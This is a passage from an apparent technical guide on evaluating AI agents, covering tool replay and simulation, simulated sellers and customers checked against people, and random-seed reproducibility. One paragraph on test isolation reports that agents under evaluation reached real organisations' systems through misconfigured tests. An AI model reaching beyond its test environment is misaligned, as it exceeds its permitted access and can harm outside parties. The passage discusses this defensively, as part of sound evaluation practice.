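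In 44% of Sonnet's cases, at least one run used a tool that another run didn't, so a recording of one run would often have lacked a result the same agent needed on its next attempt. An agent with a new model or new instructions will probably differ from the recording more often.

### When the record has no answer

Suppose the old agent searched the catalogue for "headset" and the new one searches for "headset with microphone, under $50". The record contains no result for the new search.

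The strictest response is to stop the run, as Luan and colleagues' tool does. The headset test then ends at step 2 without a verdict. Nothing false enters the results, but the outcomes of the stopped runs are unknown. If 30 of 100 runs stop and the agent passes 60 of the other 70, its success rate is 86% without the stopped runs and 60% if they count as failures. If all 30 had continued and passed, the rate would have been 90%. The developer should report the number of stopped runs next to the score.

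Some systems return an error and let the agent carry on. *Firefly* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded calls to online tools to train and test agents. Of 124,765 calls, 34.7% received an error because they were too different from anything in the record. Lu and colleagues consider this safe because they built every task from a known sequence of calls, so a very different call is unlikely to be necessary. That reasoning doesn't apply to the purchasing agent, whose narrower search may be an improvement. Returning an error would test how the agent copes with a broken catalogue instead of how well it shops.

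In Firefly's successful runs, 75.8% of calls exactly matched the known solution, while in failed runs 66.8% were very different from any recorded call. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the system doesn't leak answers to agents that depart from the known solution. But the same pattern would appear if the system caused failures by rejecting reasonable alternatives.

Another option is to return the nearest recorded result. The purchasing agent would receive the old listings, with Seller A at $52 and Seller B at $49. Seller A's price is above the $50 limit in the search, so the agent might conclude the filter is broken. In Firefly, 33.1% of calls matched the record exactly. For another 18.4%, a language model judged a recorded call to be equivalent, for example when the search terms differed only in singular or plural form. A model wrote new responses for another 13.8%, using similar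 recorded calls as a guide.

Lu and colleagues report that, excluding errors, 78.9% of the responses agents received were exact copies of real tool output. A real output can still be wrong for the agent's call. Treating "headset" and "headsets" as the same search is safe, but a recorded price for 20 units may be wrong for 25. Firefly also excludes tools that remember earlier calls or require a login, which would rule out an order tool. If a test only repeated an old "order placed" message, the database would contain no new order for the grader to check.

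The developer can avoid guessing by running the new search on a restored copy of the catalogue. That search might find a $46 listing from Seller C that never appeared in the old one. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) describes a similar check for agents that run a simulation program. The researchers rebuilt the input files and repeated 11,007 calls with the same program and database. Of the 5,009 final reports they compared with the originals, 4,971 were identical and the rest differed only in line order.

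That is close to a best case, because the program's output depended on files the researchers still had. The purchasing company can restore its own catalogue and order system but not Seller B's stock records or a courier's price service. It could write substitute programs for those and compare them with the real services. *MCP-Persona* (2026) reports such a comparison for 14 tools from the workplace app Lark. The comparison used 50 real interactions, half of them unsuccessful, and gave the real and substitute tools the same starting data. Failed calls belong in the comparison because a substitute based only on documentation tended to return generic error messages instead of the service's own.

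Finally, a language model can generate the tool's results. It might list Seller C at $46 although no such seller exists. The purchase then fails at step 5 if the order tool uses real data. If the model generates the order result too, the agent gets credit for a low price that no seller offered.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately models can stand in for tools. Seven models received a tool's code, the data before a call and the call itself, and had to predict both the tool's reply and the changes to the data. On the 300 calls that changed data, GPT-5.4 produced exactly the right reply 75.7% of the time but the right data only 22.7% of the time. No model got the data right more than 23.0% of the time.

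These scores may be somewhat harsh, since some fields held clock times that no model could have predicted, and the main tests ran the models without extended reasoning. The errors are still serious because they often don't show in the tool's reply. For four of the models, when a call made at least three changes and the predicted data were wrong, the reply was still exactly right in 50–64% of cases. For example, a simulated order tool could correctly confirm 20 headsets for $985 but leave the stock unchanged. Neither the agent nor anyone reading the messages would notice, and the next order could go through for headsets that had already been sold.

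Results invented by a model also shouldn't be saved as recordings. Guo and colleagues' system tried the saved results first, then the live service, then a model, and it saved whatever came back. A later test could therefore receive an invented result as if it were a recording. It is safer to save the model's answers in a separate file, as *GroupTravelBench* (2026) does in its tests of travel-planning agents. The model receives the eight most similar recorded calls as examples, and researchers can later repeat the model-answered calls on the real services.

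For the purchasing agent, the company's own tools should run on restored data. If a lookup has no exact match in the recordings, the nearest recorded result is acceptable as long as the difference can't affect the choice of seller or the price. Otherwise it is better to stop the run than to base a release decision on an invented price.

### OpenAI's simulator for coding tools

Some agents use too many outside systems for a developer to restore them all. A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one task, many of which read or change something outside the conversation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper on OpenAI's forecasting method, tested whether a language model could play the part of these tools. They used about 120,000 recorded runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from the company's own employees.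 The new agent ran on GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools with four aids:

- The simulator could see the original trace. It could return the recorded result for an identical call and adapt it for a similar one. It could also reproduce a lost connection, which matters because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehavior.
- It had a copy of the code as it stood at the time of the original run. For commands that needed no network or other outside data, it could run them and return the actual output.
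- It could search a database of calls and results from other conversations to see what a tool's responses normally look like.
- It had read-only access to network services, so it could look up information without changing anything.

For the purchasing agent, these would be the headset trace, the saved catalogue, other buyers' searches, and permission to see the courier's prices but not to book a delivery.

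A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw the start of a conversation with two versions of the last turn, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, which is about what guessing would produce. Each aid helped on its own, and combining them helped more. The judge might also have noticed differences in style, because GPT-5.4 had produced the real turns and GPT-5.5 the simulated ones.

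This is a good result for realism, but realistic tool output can still be wrong. If the simulator gives Seller B's delivery charge as a plausible $15 when it was really $35, the total falls from $1,015 to $995. An agent that accepts the offer then stays within its limit in the test but would exceed it in live use.

The 49.5% also applies only to this judge. Williams and colleagues alternately improved the judge's prompt and the simulator's over eight rounds, which should have made the judge harder to fool. But both relied on GPT-5.4, so the judge may miss some of the simulator's errors. A programmer who knew the code might notice them.

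In a stricter test, the developer runs the old agent in the rebuilt environment and checks whether it buys the same items at the same prices and overspends as often as it did live. When Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in the simulated environment, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in real internal use. Similar outcomes are better evidence for a release decision than the judge's score, especially since mismatches between the rebuilt and live environments caused most of the largest errors in the team's ChatGPT forecasts.

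Errors can cancel out and leave the overall rates similar, so the purchasing company could also send 200 recorded orders through its test system and compare each new database entry with the original.

### Keeping test tools away from live systems

In a cut-point replay, the tools that run live can have real effects. If the order tool still has the company's live password, 500 test runs of the headset order could cost the company $492,500. Chawla and Koul recommend running destructive tools only in a sandbox, a closed copy of the system where mistakes do no damage. Williams and colleagues warn that letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harms that the test should predict.

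Read-only access is safer but can still cause problems. The agent might include its $1,000 limit in a search on a seller's website, or a seller's system might reserve stock whenever someone requests a quote. Saved copies avoid both risks.

Isolation also keeps one test from affecting the next. If the first attempt buys 20 headsets and nobody resets the data, the second attempt starts with 20 fewer in stock. Khatchadourian's protocol therefore includes a reset between attempts whenever a tool can change the simulated data.

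Telling the agent that it is in a simulation doesn't stop it from reaching real systems. In 2026, developers disclosed that agents under evaluation had reached real organisations' systems, in some cases through misconfigured tests (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic lists precautions that could have helped, including checking every route to the internet before a run and monitoring the logs in real time. For the purchasing agent, the developer can block all network traffic except to the test machines and issue test passwords that live systems reject. Before the first run, the developer should try to reach an outside address and place a live order from inside the test environment, and confirm that both attempts fail.

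## Building simulated counterparties and checking them against people

Once the catalogue and order system are restored, the purchasing agent still needs sellers to bargain with. The developer has to specify each simulated seller's goal, what information it has that the buyer doesn't, and when it stops negotiating. Otherwise, the model playing the seller will fill in these details, probably differently in each run.

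### Specifying a seller

This specification for Seller A uses invented figures that fit the headset trace.

| Field | Seller A |
|---|---|
| Goal | Sell 20 headsets at the highest price the buyer will pay |
| Private information | 60 headsets in stock; lowest acceptable price $46 each; delivery costs the buyer $45 |
| Limits | No price below $46, no free delivery, nothing outside the catalogue |
| Manner | Short messages with prices per headset; mentions delivery only in a full quote or when the buyer asks |
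| Patience | Starts at $52, offers $47 at the first request for a discount, then $46.50 and finally $46 in answer to further offers |
| Response to a leak | If the buyer reveals its limit, asks for the highest price that fits it and makes no more cuts |
| Stopping rule | Accepts any offer at or above its current price; leaves if the buyer turns down $46 or sends eight messages without an offer |

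These figures determine in advance what counts as a good result. The lowest possible total is 20 × $46 + $45 = $965. An agent that reveals its $1,000 limit in its first message will get a price of $47.75 and pay exactly $1,000, so the leak costs the company $35. If the developer raises the lowest price to $48, the lowest possible total becomes $1,005 and the agent should leave without ordering from Seller A. Without some scenarios like this, an agent that always closes a deal would look perfect. The specification also assumes that the seller doesn't learn from earlier deals or coordinate with other sellers.

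Recordings can supply many of the fields. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) extracts a profile from each real session between a person and an agent. The profile covers what the person wanted, their constraints and preferences, their manner, and what would make them stop. The new conversation then runs until the simulated user ends it or it reaches 30 turns.

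Some fields are hard to recover this way. The recorded quote of $47 shows only that Seller A's lowest price was $47 or less. A recorded seller's manner is also partly a response to the old agent. If Seller A became curt because the old agent asked the same question three times, a profile that lists "curt" as a trait is unfair to a new agent that asks once.

### Simulated customers who don't leave

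The outcome of a negotiation depends heavily on whether the other side is willing to walk away. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Liang Chen (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones, using 2,790 sales conversations between a deployed AI agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, Chen had a model write the customer's next message based on the real messages so far. A model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

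Among customers who never paid, 25.1% of the real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. The share about weighing up a purchase was 21.9% for real messages and 40.1% for simulated ones. On average, the simulated messages were 0.40 steps too close to buying for these customers and 0.09 steps too close for those who did pay.

Chen's main evidence is the contrast between the two groups, but it is weaker than it looks. The simulator was given only the conversation so far and some facts about the customer, not whether the customer later paid. Customers who are about to drop out will tend to be more resistant than others with the same history. So even if a simulator produced the right mix of responses to each history, its responses would seem too keen for the eventual non-buyers and too reluctant for the buyers. The responses from Chen's simulator were too keen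 for both groups, however, which does indicate a bias towards buying.

Chen also tried telling the simulator that it could be uninterested, curt or impatient. The average bias fell to about a fifth, but the contrast between the groups hardly changed, and Chen concludes that better prompting won't solve the problem. Since some contrast would remain even with a perfect simulator, the instruction may have worked better than Chen thinks.

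Similarly, a simulated seller might keep negotiating with the purchasing agent however low the agent's offers go. The test would then not penalize very low offers, even though a live seller might stop replying to them. The developer can avoid much of this problem by having ordinary code, instead of a language model, apply the rule for when the simulated seller stops replying.

### Scripted, prompted and structured simulators

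A scripted seller is a program with fixed rules and message templates. It looks for a price in the buyer's message and answers with the next price on its list. Its behavior is easy to inspect and repeat, but it can't answer sensibly if the agent asks whether the headsets come with a warranty.

For a freely prompted seller, the developer gives the whole specification to a language model and asks it to play the part. The model can respond to any question, but it may reveal the $46 limit or accept $44 because the buyer gave a good reason.

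A structured simulator uses a model for language and fixed rules for decisions. BRIDGE, the simulated user in Chen and colleagues' TurnFlow benchmark, works this way. Adapted to Seller A, one turn would go like this:

1. A model reads the agent's reply and fills in a form. If the agent asks for $45 each and wants to know whether that includes delivery, the form records the offer, the question, and the fact that the agent hasn't revealed its budget. BRIDGE's own form covers what the agent did and asked, which requirements its reply met, what information is missing, and how tense the conversation has become.
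2. Fixed rules choose the seller's next act. The offer is below $46 and the seller's last price was $47, so the rules select a counteroffer of $46.50 and an answer about delivery. BRIDGE's rules follow a set order of priority among acts such as correcting the agent, supplying missing information, exposing a contradiction and closing the topic.
3. A model puts the act into words in the seller's manner, for example "$46.50 each for 20, delivery is another $45."

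If the developer withholds the $46 limit from the model in step 3, that model can't reveal it. Step 1 is the weak point because a model that misreads $45 as the price of the whole order will trigger the wrong rule, and the seller's reply will make no sense as an answer to the agent.

Chen and colleagues compared BRIDGE with two simpler simulated users in 40 scenarios. One was prompted freely and had access to the whole scenario. The other was given fixed instructions before the conversation about what to reveal at each turn. A conversation passed if the simulated user asked the final test question at the right point, revealed every fact needed to answer it, and neither contradicted the scenario nor gave away the answer. BRIDGE passed in 35 scenarios, the user with fixed instructions in 14, and the freely prompted user in 3.

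In one scenario, a parent has to choose a children's camp that costs no more than 500 yuan and doesn't clash with a Saturday swimming lesson. The freely prompted simulated user moved the lesson, raised the budget and chose a camp that broke the original constraints, so testers could no longer tell from the agent's answer whether it had kept track of them. A simulated seller that drops below its lowest price would spoil a negotiation test in the same way.

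Chen and colleagues designed BRIDGE to meet these criteria, which gave it an advantage, but a gap of 35 to 3 is too large for generous marking to explain. The check measures only whether a simulator follows its scenario, and a simulated seller could do that perfectly while behaving unlike any real seller. Three annotators rated the naturalness of BRIDGE's conversations 4.4 out of 5, but they didn't rate any real conversations for comparison.

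### τ-bench's simulated customer

The main comparisons with people use τ-bench, a customer-service test in which a model plays the customer. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released it in 2024, and many later tests share its set-up. The simulated customer follows a written instruction that the agent can't see. The agent talks to the customer, uses tools to read and change a database, and must follow the company's policies. A program then checks whether the database matches the one correct final state and whether the agent's messages contain the required information. The original version has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

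A practice task reproduced on Steel.dev's *tau bench* page describes a patient, shy customer who wants to return a portable charger. Before confirming, the customer decides to return a bookshelf and a cycling helmet as well. The instruction gives the customer a goal, a manner and a change of mind, but no point at which to give up. Liang Chen notes that τ-bench's simulator ends the conversation only when it has achieved the goal in its instruction.

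Sierra released τ²-bench in June 2025, adding tasks in which the agent has to guide the customer through actions the customer must take. The current version, τ³-bench, dates from March 2026 and adds spoken conversations, tasks that require searching for information, and corrections to faulty tasks. The *Benchmark* page of Princeton HAL's agent leaderboard also uses a cleaned-up selection of the airline tasks in its main results. The two human studies below used the original version, so their exact success rates may reflect some faulty tasks. Their results also don't show how well simulated customers work in the newer spoken and search tasks.

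### Participants from four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the model that played the customer. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, completed 67.0% of the retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each figure is an average of three runs, which varied by a few points, so the nine-point gap between the lowest and highest rates is probably real, but its size is uncertain. A gap this large could make one agent look better than another if the developer tested them with different simulators.

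They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 retail tasks. To vary the difficulty, they had run each candidate task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and they chose three tasks for each number of successes, from zero to five.

The simulated success rates were too low for some tasks and too high for others. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of US participants on tasks it had failed in every simulated run, but with only 39.0% on tasks it had completed in 60% of simulated runs. Across the six levels of simulated success, the average error was 15.1 percentage points.

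Most of this disappears in the overall average. Because of how the tasks were selected, the simulated success rate across the six levels is exactly 50%, while the rate with US participants was 45.2%. A developer who compared only these totals would think the simulator was off by about five points.

Part of the error on the hardest tasks is probably due to chance. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five runs in a row about a third of the time, so on tasks picked for having no successes, its success rate should rise in any new test, whether the customers are human or simulated. The overestimate at the 60% level is harder to explain by chance. GPT-4o's average with itself as customer was 67.8%, so new results should have risen slightly from 60% toward that average. Instead they fell to 39.0%, though that level contains only three tasks.

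The simulator also matched some groups better than others. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The simulator's average error was 11.7 points for the Standard American English speakers and 20.3 points for the AAVE speakers. Among people aged 18 to 34, the error was 13.0 points for the Standard American English speakers and 18.9 for both the AAVE speakers and the Indian participants. It was 15.6 for Kenyans and 17.6 for Nigerians.

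Seshadri and colleagues compared every group with the same simulated results, so the larger error for AAVE speakers partly reflects the agent's lower success with them. This is still a serious fault in the test, because a developer relying on the simulated customer would not have learned that the agent served these speakers worse. Differences in success between the countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

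The failures had different causes too. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with real ones. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users and 24.5% of those with real users. They blamed the user alone for 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the real ones. Real customers misunderstood instructions or did only part of their task. A purchasing agent will face the same problem when a seller quotes for the wrong headset, and a simulated seller that always follows its instructions won't show whether the agent notices.

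### 31 simulators and 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks, about three per task, and then put 31 models in the same role. The agent ran on GPT-5.2 throughout.

The simulated customers were more uniform and cooperative. These figures compare people with GPT-4o, one of the less convincing simulators.

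| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| suggest trying something else | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The person playing the customer gave a name and postcode with no other words, had to correct them, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number when the agent asked for it, and finished in three turns.

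Zhou, Sun and colleagues combine six measures of behavior, task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers.

The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Its completion rate was higher with most general-purpose models playing the customer than with people. The researchers call this an "easy mode" and suggest that the agent benefits because simulated customers volunteer information and stay cooperative when the agent makes mistakes.

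But a simulator that doesn't sound human can still give a fairly accurate success rate. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 out of 100 for communication style, but success rates with it differed from those with people by an average of 9.6 points across difficulty levels. On the same measure, groups of people differed from each other by 8.1 points, and some other simulators were off by about 20. A developer who wants to predict success therefore can't choose a simulator by how human it sounds.

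Telling a simulator to act more like a person can make the measured success rates less accurate. In a trial on 50 tasks, Zhou, Sun and colleagues told their simulator, GPT-5-mini, to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and get frustrated after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people, but the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people. The error in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points. The trial was small and tested only one prompt.

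Another option is to train a model on real conversations. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), Naous and colleagues found that assistants scored substantially lower with more realistic user models trained this way. But a lower score doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic. In Zhou, Sun and colleagues' comparison, agents had lower success rates with all four models specially trained to simulate users or behave like humans than they did with people. One of these models, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened conversations by introducing itself as a customer-service agent.

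Simulated users are also too generous as judges. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the human participants, it scored how human the agent seemed higher on average by 55% of the scale's range, and the agent overall higher by 18%. It was lenient mainly about the experience, and was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

All these participants, like those in Seshadri and colleagues' study, were playing a role, so none of them lost money or had to keep a product they didn't want. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also used GPT-5 to filter out conversations with poor role-playing. In a check of 51 conversations, it rejected six of the 40 that one of the researchers had accepted. If confused or careless people were more likely to fail this filter, the remaining conversations are tidier than real customer service, and the true gap could be larger.

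### What simulators are still useful for

Zhou, Sun and colleagues still recommend simulators for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons of agents. Participants in Seshadri and colleagues' study took about nine minutes per conversation, so 1,000 conversations would take roughly 150 hours. A developer who changes the purchasing agent's instructions every day can't repeat that after each change. Simulated sellers can also run the same scenario for every candidate, including situations that people would rarely produce on request.

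An error in the absolute success rate may matter little when comparing two agents. If simulated sellers raise both agents' results by ten points, the better agent still scores higher. Neither human study tested whether simulators shift different agents' results equally, because people dealt with only one agent in each study. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also ran their simulators with a second agent, and the simulators' ranking by realism stayed mostly the same, but no people talked to that agent.

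The errors could easily affect one agent more than another. Suppose one purchasing agent always asks about delivery charges and another relies on sellers to mention them. Simulated sellers that volunteer everything would help only the second agent, and the test could fail to show the first agent's advantage.

The sellers in the running example are themselves AI agents, so the simulated sellers should resemble AI agents rather than people. Long, polite messages may therefore be accurate. It matters more whether the simulated sellers reduce prices, withhold information and refuse offers as the real sellers' agents do, because those behaviors depend on instructions that the developer can't see.

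### A procedure for checking the simulator

For the purchasing agent, the check could go like this:

1. Choose a sample of scenarios that covers each type of order and includes easy and hard negotiations. Have sales staff play the sellers from the same specifications, against the same version of the agent. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend this kind of smaller human test alongside a large simulated one. Where recordings of negotiations with real sellers' agents exist, compare those too. The staff should include people who write in the languages and dialects that real sellers use.
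2. Compare behavior across the whole sample. Useful measures include how often sellers leave, how much they reduce the price, how many messages they send, and whether they mention delivery before the agent asks. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compares real and simulated conversations on eight dimensions in this way, because judging them one at a time can miss overall patterns. A seller that cuts its price by exactly $5 looks normal, but 100 sellers that all do so don't.
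3. Compare success separately for easy and hard scenarios and for different groups of sellers. Use separate runs to decide which scenarios are hard, so that chance failures don't distort the comparison.
4. Put deliberate faults into the simulator and see whether the check finds them. One faulty seller could ignore its lowest price, and another could give better deals to the new agent than to the old one.
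5. Use some of the human conversations to improve the simulator and keep the rest for testing it.
6. Repeat the simulated tests with at least three different models playing the seller. Report the lowest and highest results next to the human one.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues found that existing checks miss serious faults, which supports including step 4. They planted ten, including a changed goal, missing constraints and approval of broken work. Evaluation methods from three earlier studies each detected only five or six. None detected a simulated user that favored one agent, although this bias changed the agents' scores and ranks. Simulated users that approved broken work even received higher combined scores than normal ones. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' own method detected all ten faults, but they developed it in response to these failures, so it still needs a test on faults someone else chose.

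Comparisons of behavior should also go beyond totals. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) built simulated copies of 40 people who had shopped with Amazon's assistant Rufus. The copies mostly matched the shoppers' decisions about whether to buy, with an F1 score of 0.9, but only about 2% of the pairs of shopper and copy chose the same product. A simulated seller could similarly agree to about the right number of deals but at the wrong prices.

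The range in step 6 depends partly on how the simulator works. When Chen and colleagues replaced the model behind BRIDGE, the pass rates of four tested models changed by at most four points over 100 scenarios, and their ranking stayed the same. BRIDGE keeps its decision rules when the model changes, which may explain why the results changed less than the nine points in τ-bench, although the tasks also differed.

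Suppose the purchasing agent succeeds in 72%, 75% and 81% of negotiations with three simulated sellers, and in 66% of 50 negotiations with sales staff. The developer should report all four results instead of averaging the simulated ones to 76%. The range of 72–81% shows how much the success rate varies between simulators, but all three could be too cooperative. The human result has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the developer can't tell from it whether the agent meets a 70% target. Another thousand negotiations with the same simulators wouldn't reduce that uncertainty, so the developer would need more negotiations with people.

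## Setting random seeds and repeating runs

The purchasing agent's success rate will change from one batch of runs to the next, even when the same simulator plays the seller. Fixing the seed removes only part of this variation, because the language models' output can change when the seed doesn't.

### What a seed can control

A negotiation test can use random numbers for four purposes.

| What the program draws | In the headset order | What the same seed gives |
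|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Which 300 orders to test out of a pool of 5,000 | The same orders |
| The counterparty's traits | Seller A's lowest price and patience | The same seller |
| Events in the environment | Whether the order tool times out | The same fault, if the program ties it to a particular call |
| Tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model produces one at a time) | The wording of the agent's messages and the seller's | The same wording, if the server also computes the same probabilities |

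The developer's own code generates the scenarios, sellers and tool faults, so they should be easy to repeat, but using a shared stream of random numbers can make them differ between runs.

Suppose seed 41 produces a sequence that starts 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.03. The program uses one number to decide whether a catalogue search fails, the next to set Seller A's lowest price between $45 and $50, and the next to decide whether the order tool times out. A search or order fails if its number is below 0.05. The old agent searches once, and the search works (0.62). Seller A's lowest price is $46.55 (0.31), and the order goes through (0.88).

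The new agent searches twice, and its second search uses up the 0.31. Seller A's lowest price is now $49.40, and the order tool times out. Twenty headsets at $49.40 plus $45 for delivery cost $1,033, which is over the new agent's limit. Both agents had the same seed, but one extra search gave the new agent a much harder test.

Separate streams prevent this. The program builds a label for each source of chance, such as "seed 41, headset order, Seller A, lowest price", and uses it to compute the starting number for a separate random number generator. For events during the run, the label can include the event, such as "third call to the order tool", so an extra search can't move the time-out. The developer can also add a new kind of fault without changing any existing seller.

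Adding numbers together to get seeds can produce duplicates. If each seed is the scenario number plus the stream number, scenario 5 with stream 2 and scenario 6 with stream 1 both get seed 7, and draws that should be independent will be identical. Negotiations that run in parallel also need separate generators. If they share one, the numbers each negotiation gets depend on which draws first, and that can change with the speed of the computer.

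### Replays that lose their place in the random sequence

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) measured how much the generator matters in AppWorld, a test environment where agents write code to carry out tasks in simulated apps such as a phone, Gmail and Spotify. They reran the code from all 71 failures in a set of 147 recorded runs, without a language model. A replay counted as a match if the printed outputs, the database changes and the verdict all agreed with the record in two separate attempts.

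Forty-two of the 71 runs matched with the declared settings, which included a starting seed. The number rose to 68 when Liu and Lu also reset the random number generator to that seed before every step.

In 25 of the 29 runs that failed to match under the declared settings, the first difference was a printed expiry time for a login credential, which AppWorld draws at random. All 41 runs with at most one login matched with either method. Of the 30 runs with more logins, one matched under the declared settings and 27 matched when the generator was reset.

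These differences rarely affected the end result. When Liu and Lu compared only the database and the verdict, 66 runs matched under the declared settings and 70 with resets, so the gap shrank from 26 runs to 4. The remaining four runs had the right verdict but different data in the phone app, including password-reset codes. One run never finished within the time limit, so its end state is unknown. A live agent might have reacted to the different text, but re-executing recorded code can't show whether it would.

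A matching end state also doesn't guarantee that a test can safely continue from it. In one run of 65 steps, both methods passed every check and produced identical database rows. Liu and Lu then sent the same request for a password-reset code to both copies. Each copy returned the same success message, but the databases differed afterward because the two generators were at different points. The difference disappeared when Liu and Lu put both generators in the same state before the request.

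Resetting the generator before every step can make separate draws identical, so it isn't a general remedy. In the same 65-step run, the 20 logins produced 20 different credentials under the declared settings but only one with resets. Liu and Lu wrote a short program that logs out of the current session and then uses the first credential to edit a playlist. The edit worked under the declared settings but failed with resets, because the logout had cancelled the credential that every session shared. A purchasing test with such resets could give two orders the same random order number.

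The audit covers one old version of AppWorld and one agent's failures, so the 26-run gap isn't a typical rate. A check of 12 runs in another test suite found no mismatches.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found a similar fault in saved snapshots. Their test environment had tools that failed at random, and a fixed script replaced the agent. They saved 24 runs partway through, restored five copies of each with the same seed, and let them continue. The copies always agreed with one another. They differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time, about as often as runs with unrelated random numbers would differ.

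The snapshots had left out the generator's position in its sequence, and saving that position removed every difference. A developer who checked only that the restored copies agreed with each other would have missed the fault. So would one who compared only the final verdicts, which never changed because the script kept retrying failed calls.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a reporting standard for claims that something in an agent's history caused a failure. Suppose the purchasing agent revealed its budget, and the developer blames an earlier message from Seller B. To test this, the developer restores the run to the point just before the leak, removes the message, and lets the same agent continue. The standard also requires the developer to continue from the same point with the history unedited and report how often the result matches the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call this rate a replay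 certificate.

How closely a restored run must match the live one depends on the claim. If the developer wants to explain why a particular run went wrong, the restored run must match the original exactly when it uses the same random numbers. If the claim is about how often the agent leaks its budget, the leak rates in restored and live runs only need to agree within a margin the developer sets in advance, but both kinds of run must be repeated many times.

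This seems a reasonable demand to make of anyone who explains a failure from a replay. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp haven't yet applied the full standard to an agent, and they warn that exact agreement may be impossible with a model hosted on a provider's servers.

### Why a seed doesn't fix a hosted model's output

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server uses a random number to pick one. Setting the seed fixes the random number but not the probabilities, so two runs with the same seed can differ. Suppose the purchasing agent's next word is "accept" with probability 0.52 and "counter" with probability 0.48. A random number of 0.51 selects "accept". If the server computes 0.50 for "accept" in the next run, the same random number selects "counter".

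Setting the temperature to zero removes random sampling, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in the calculation can still change which one the model picks.

Such changes occur because computers round their results, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total, 100.8, rounds to 101.

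A server usually processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued in 2025 that hosted models answer identical requests differently mainly because the load on the server varies, and batch size varies with it. The developer of the purchasing agent can't control how many other customers are using the server.

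Results depend on the hardware too. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* presents a way to remove the differences that arise when the same model runs on different numbers of processors. A provider can also update its systems or the model between two test runs, and setting a seed cannot prevent any differences this causes.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the probabilities in four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters change when the same questions are run in batches with different other questions. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 changed far less. The purchasing agent's behavior should therefore vary most where accepting and bargaining are both fairly likely.

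Longer runs are also more likely to contain a change. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, a run of 5,000 tokens has about a 39% chance of containing at least one changed token, and everything after the first change may differ.

### What providers and inference engines offer

OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes a seed setting that makes output "(mostly) deterministic" and a fingerprint that changes when OpenAI alters its systems. According to an older OpenAI guide, such changes happen a few times a year. Microsoft offers the same settings but warns that answers can vary even when the seed and fingerprint both match, and that longer answers tend to vary more.

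OpenAI may also be phasing out the seed setting. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users report that it is deprecated in the Chat Completions interface and unavailable in the Responses interface. These reports are not an official announcement.

Some of Anthropic's models no longer let developers set the temperature to zero. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies, says that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says the same of Sonnet 5. Griptape's *anthropic_utils*, part of a programming library, treats every later Opus release, including Opus 5, the same way. A test log can therefore show a temperature of zero that had no effect, much like the zeros in Khatchadourian's logs.

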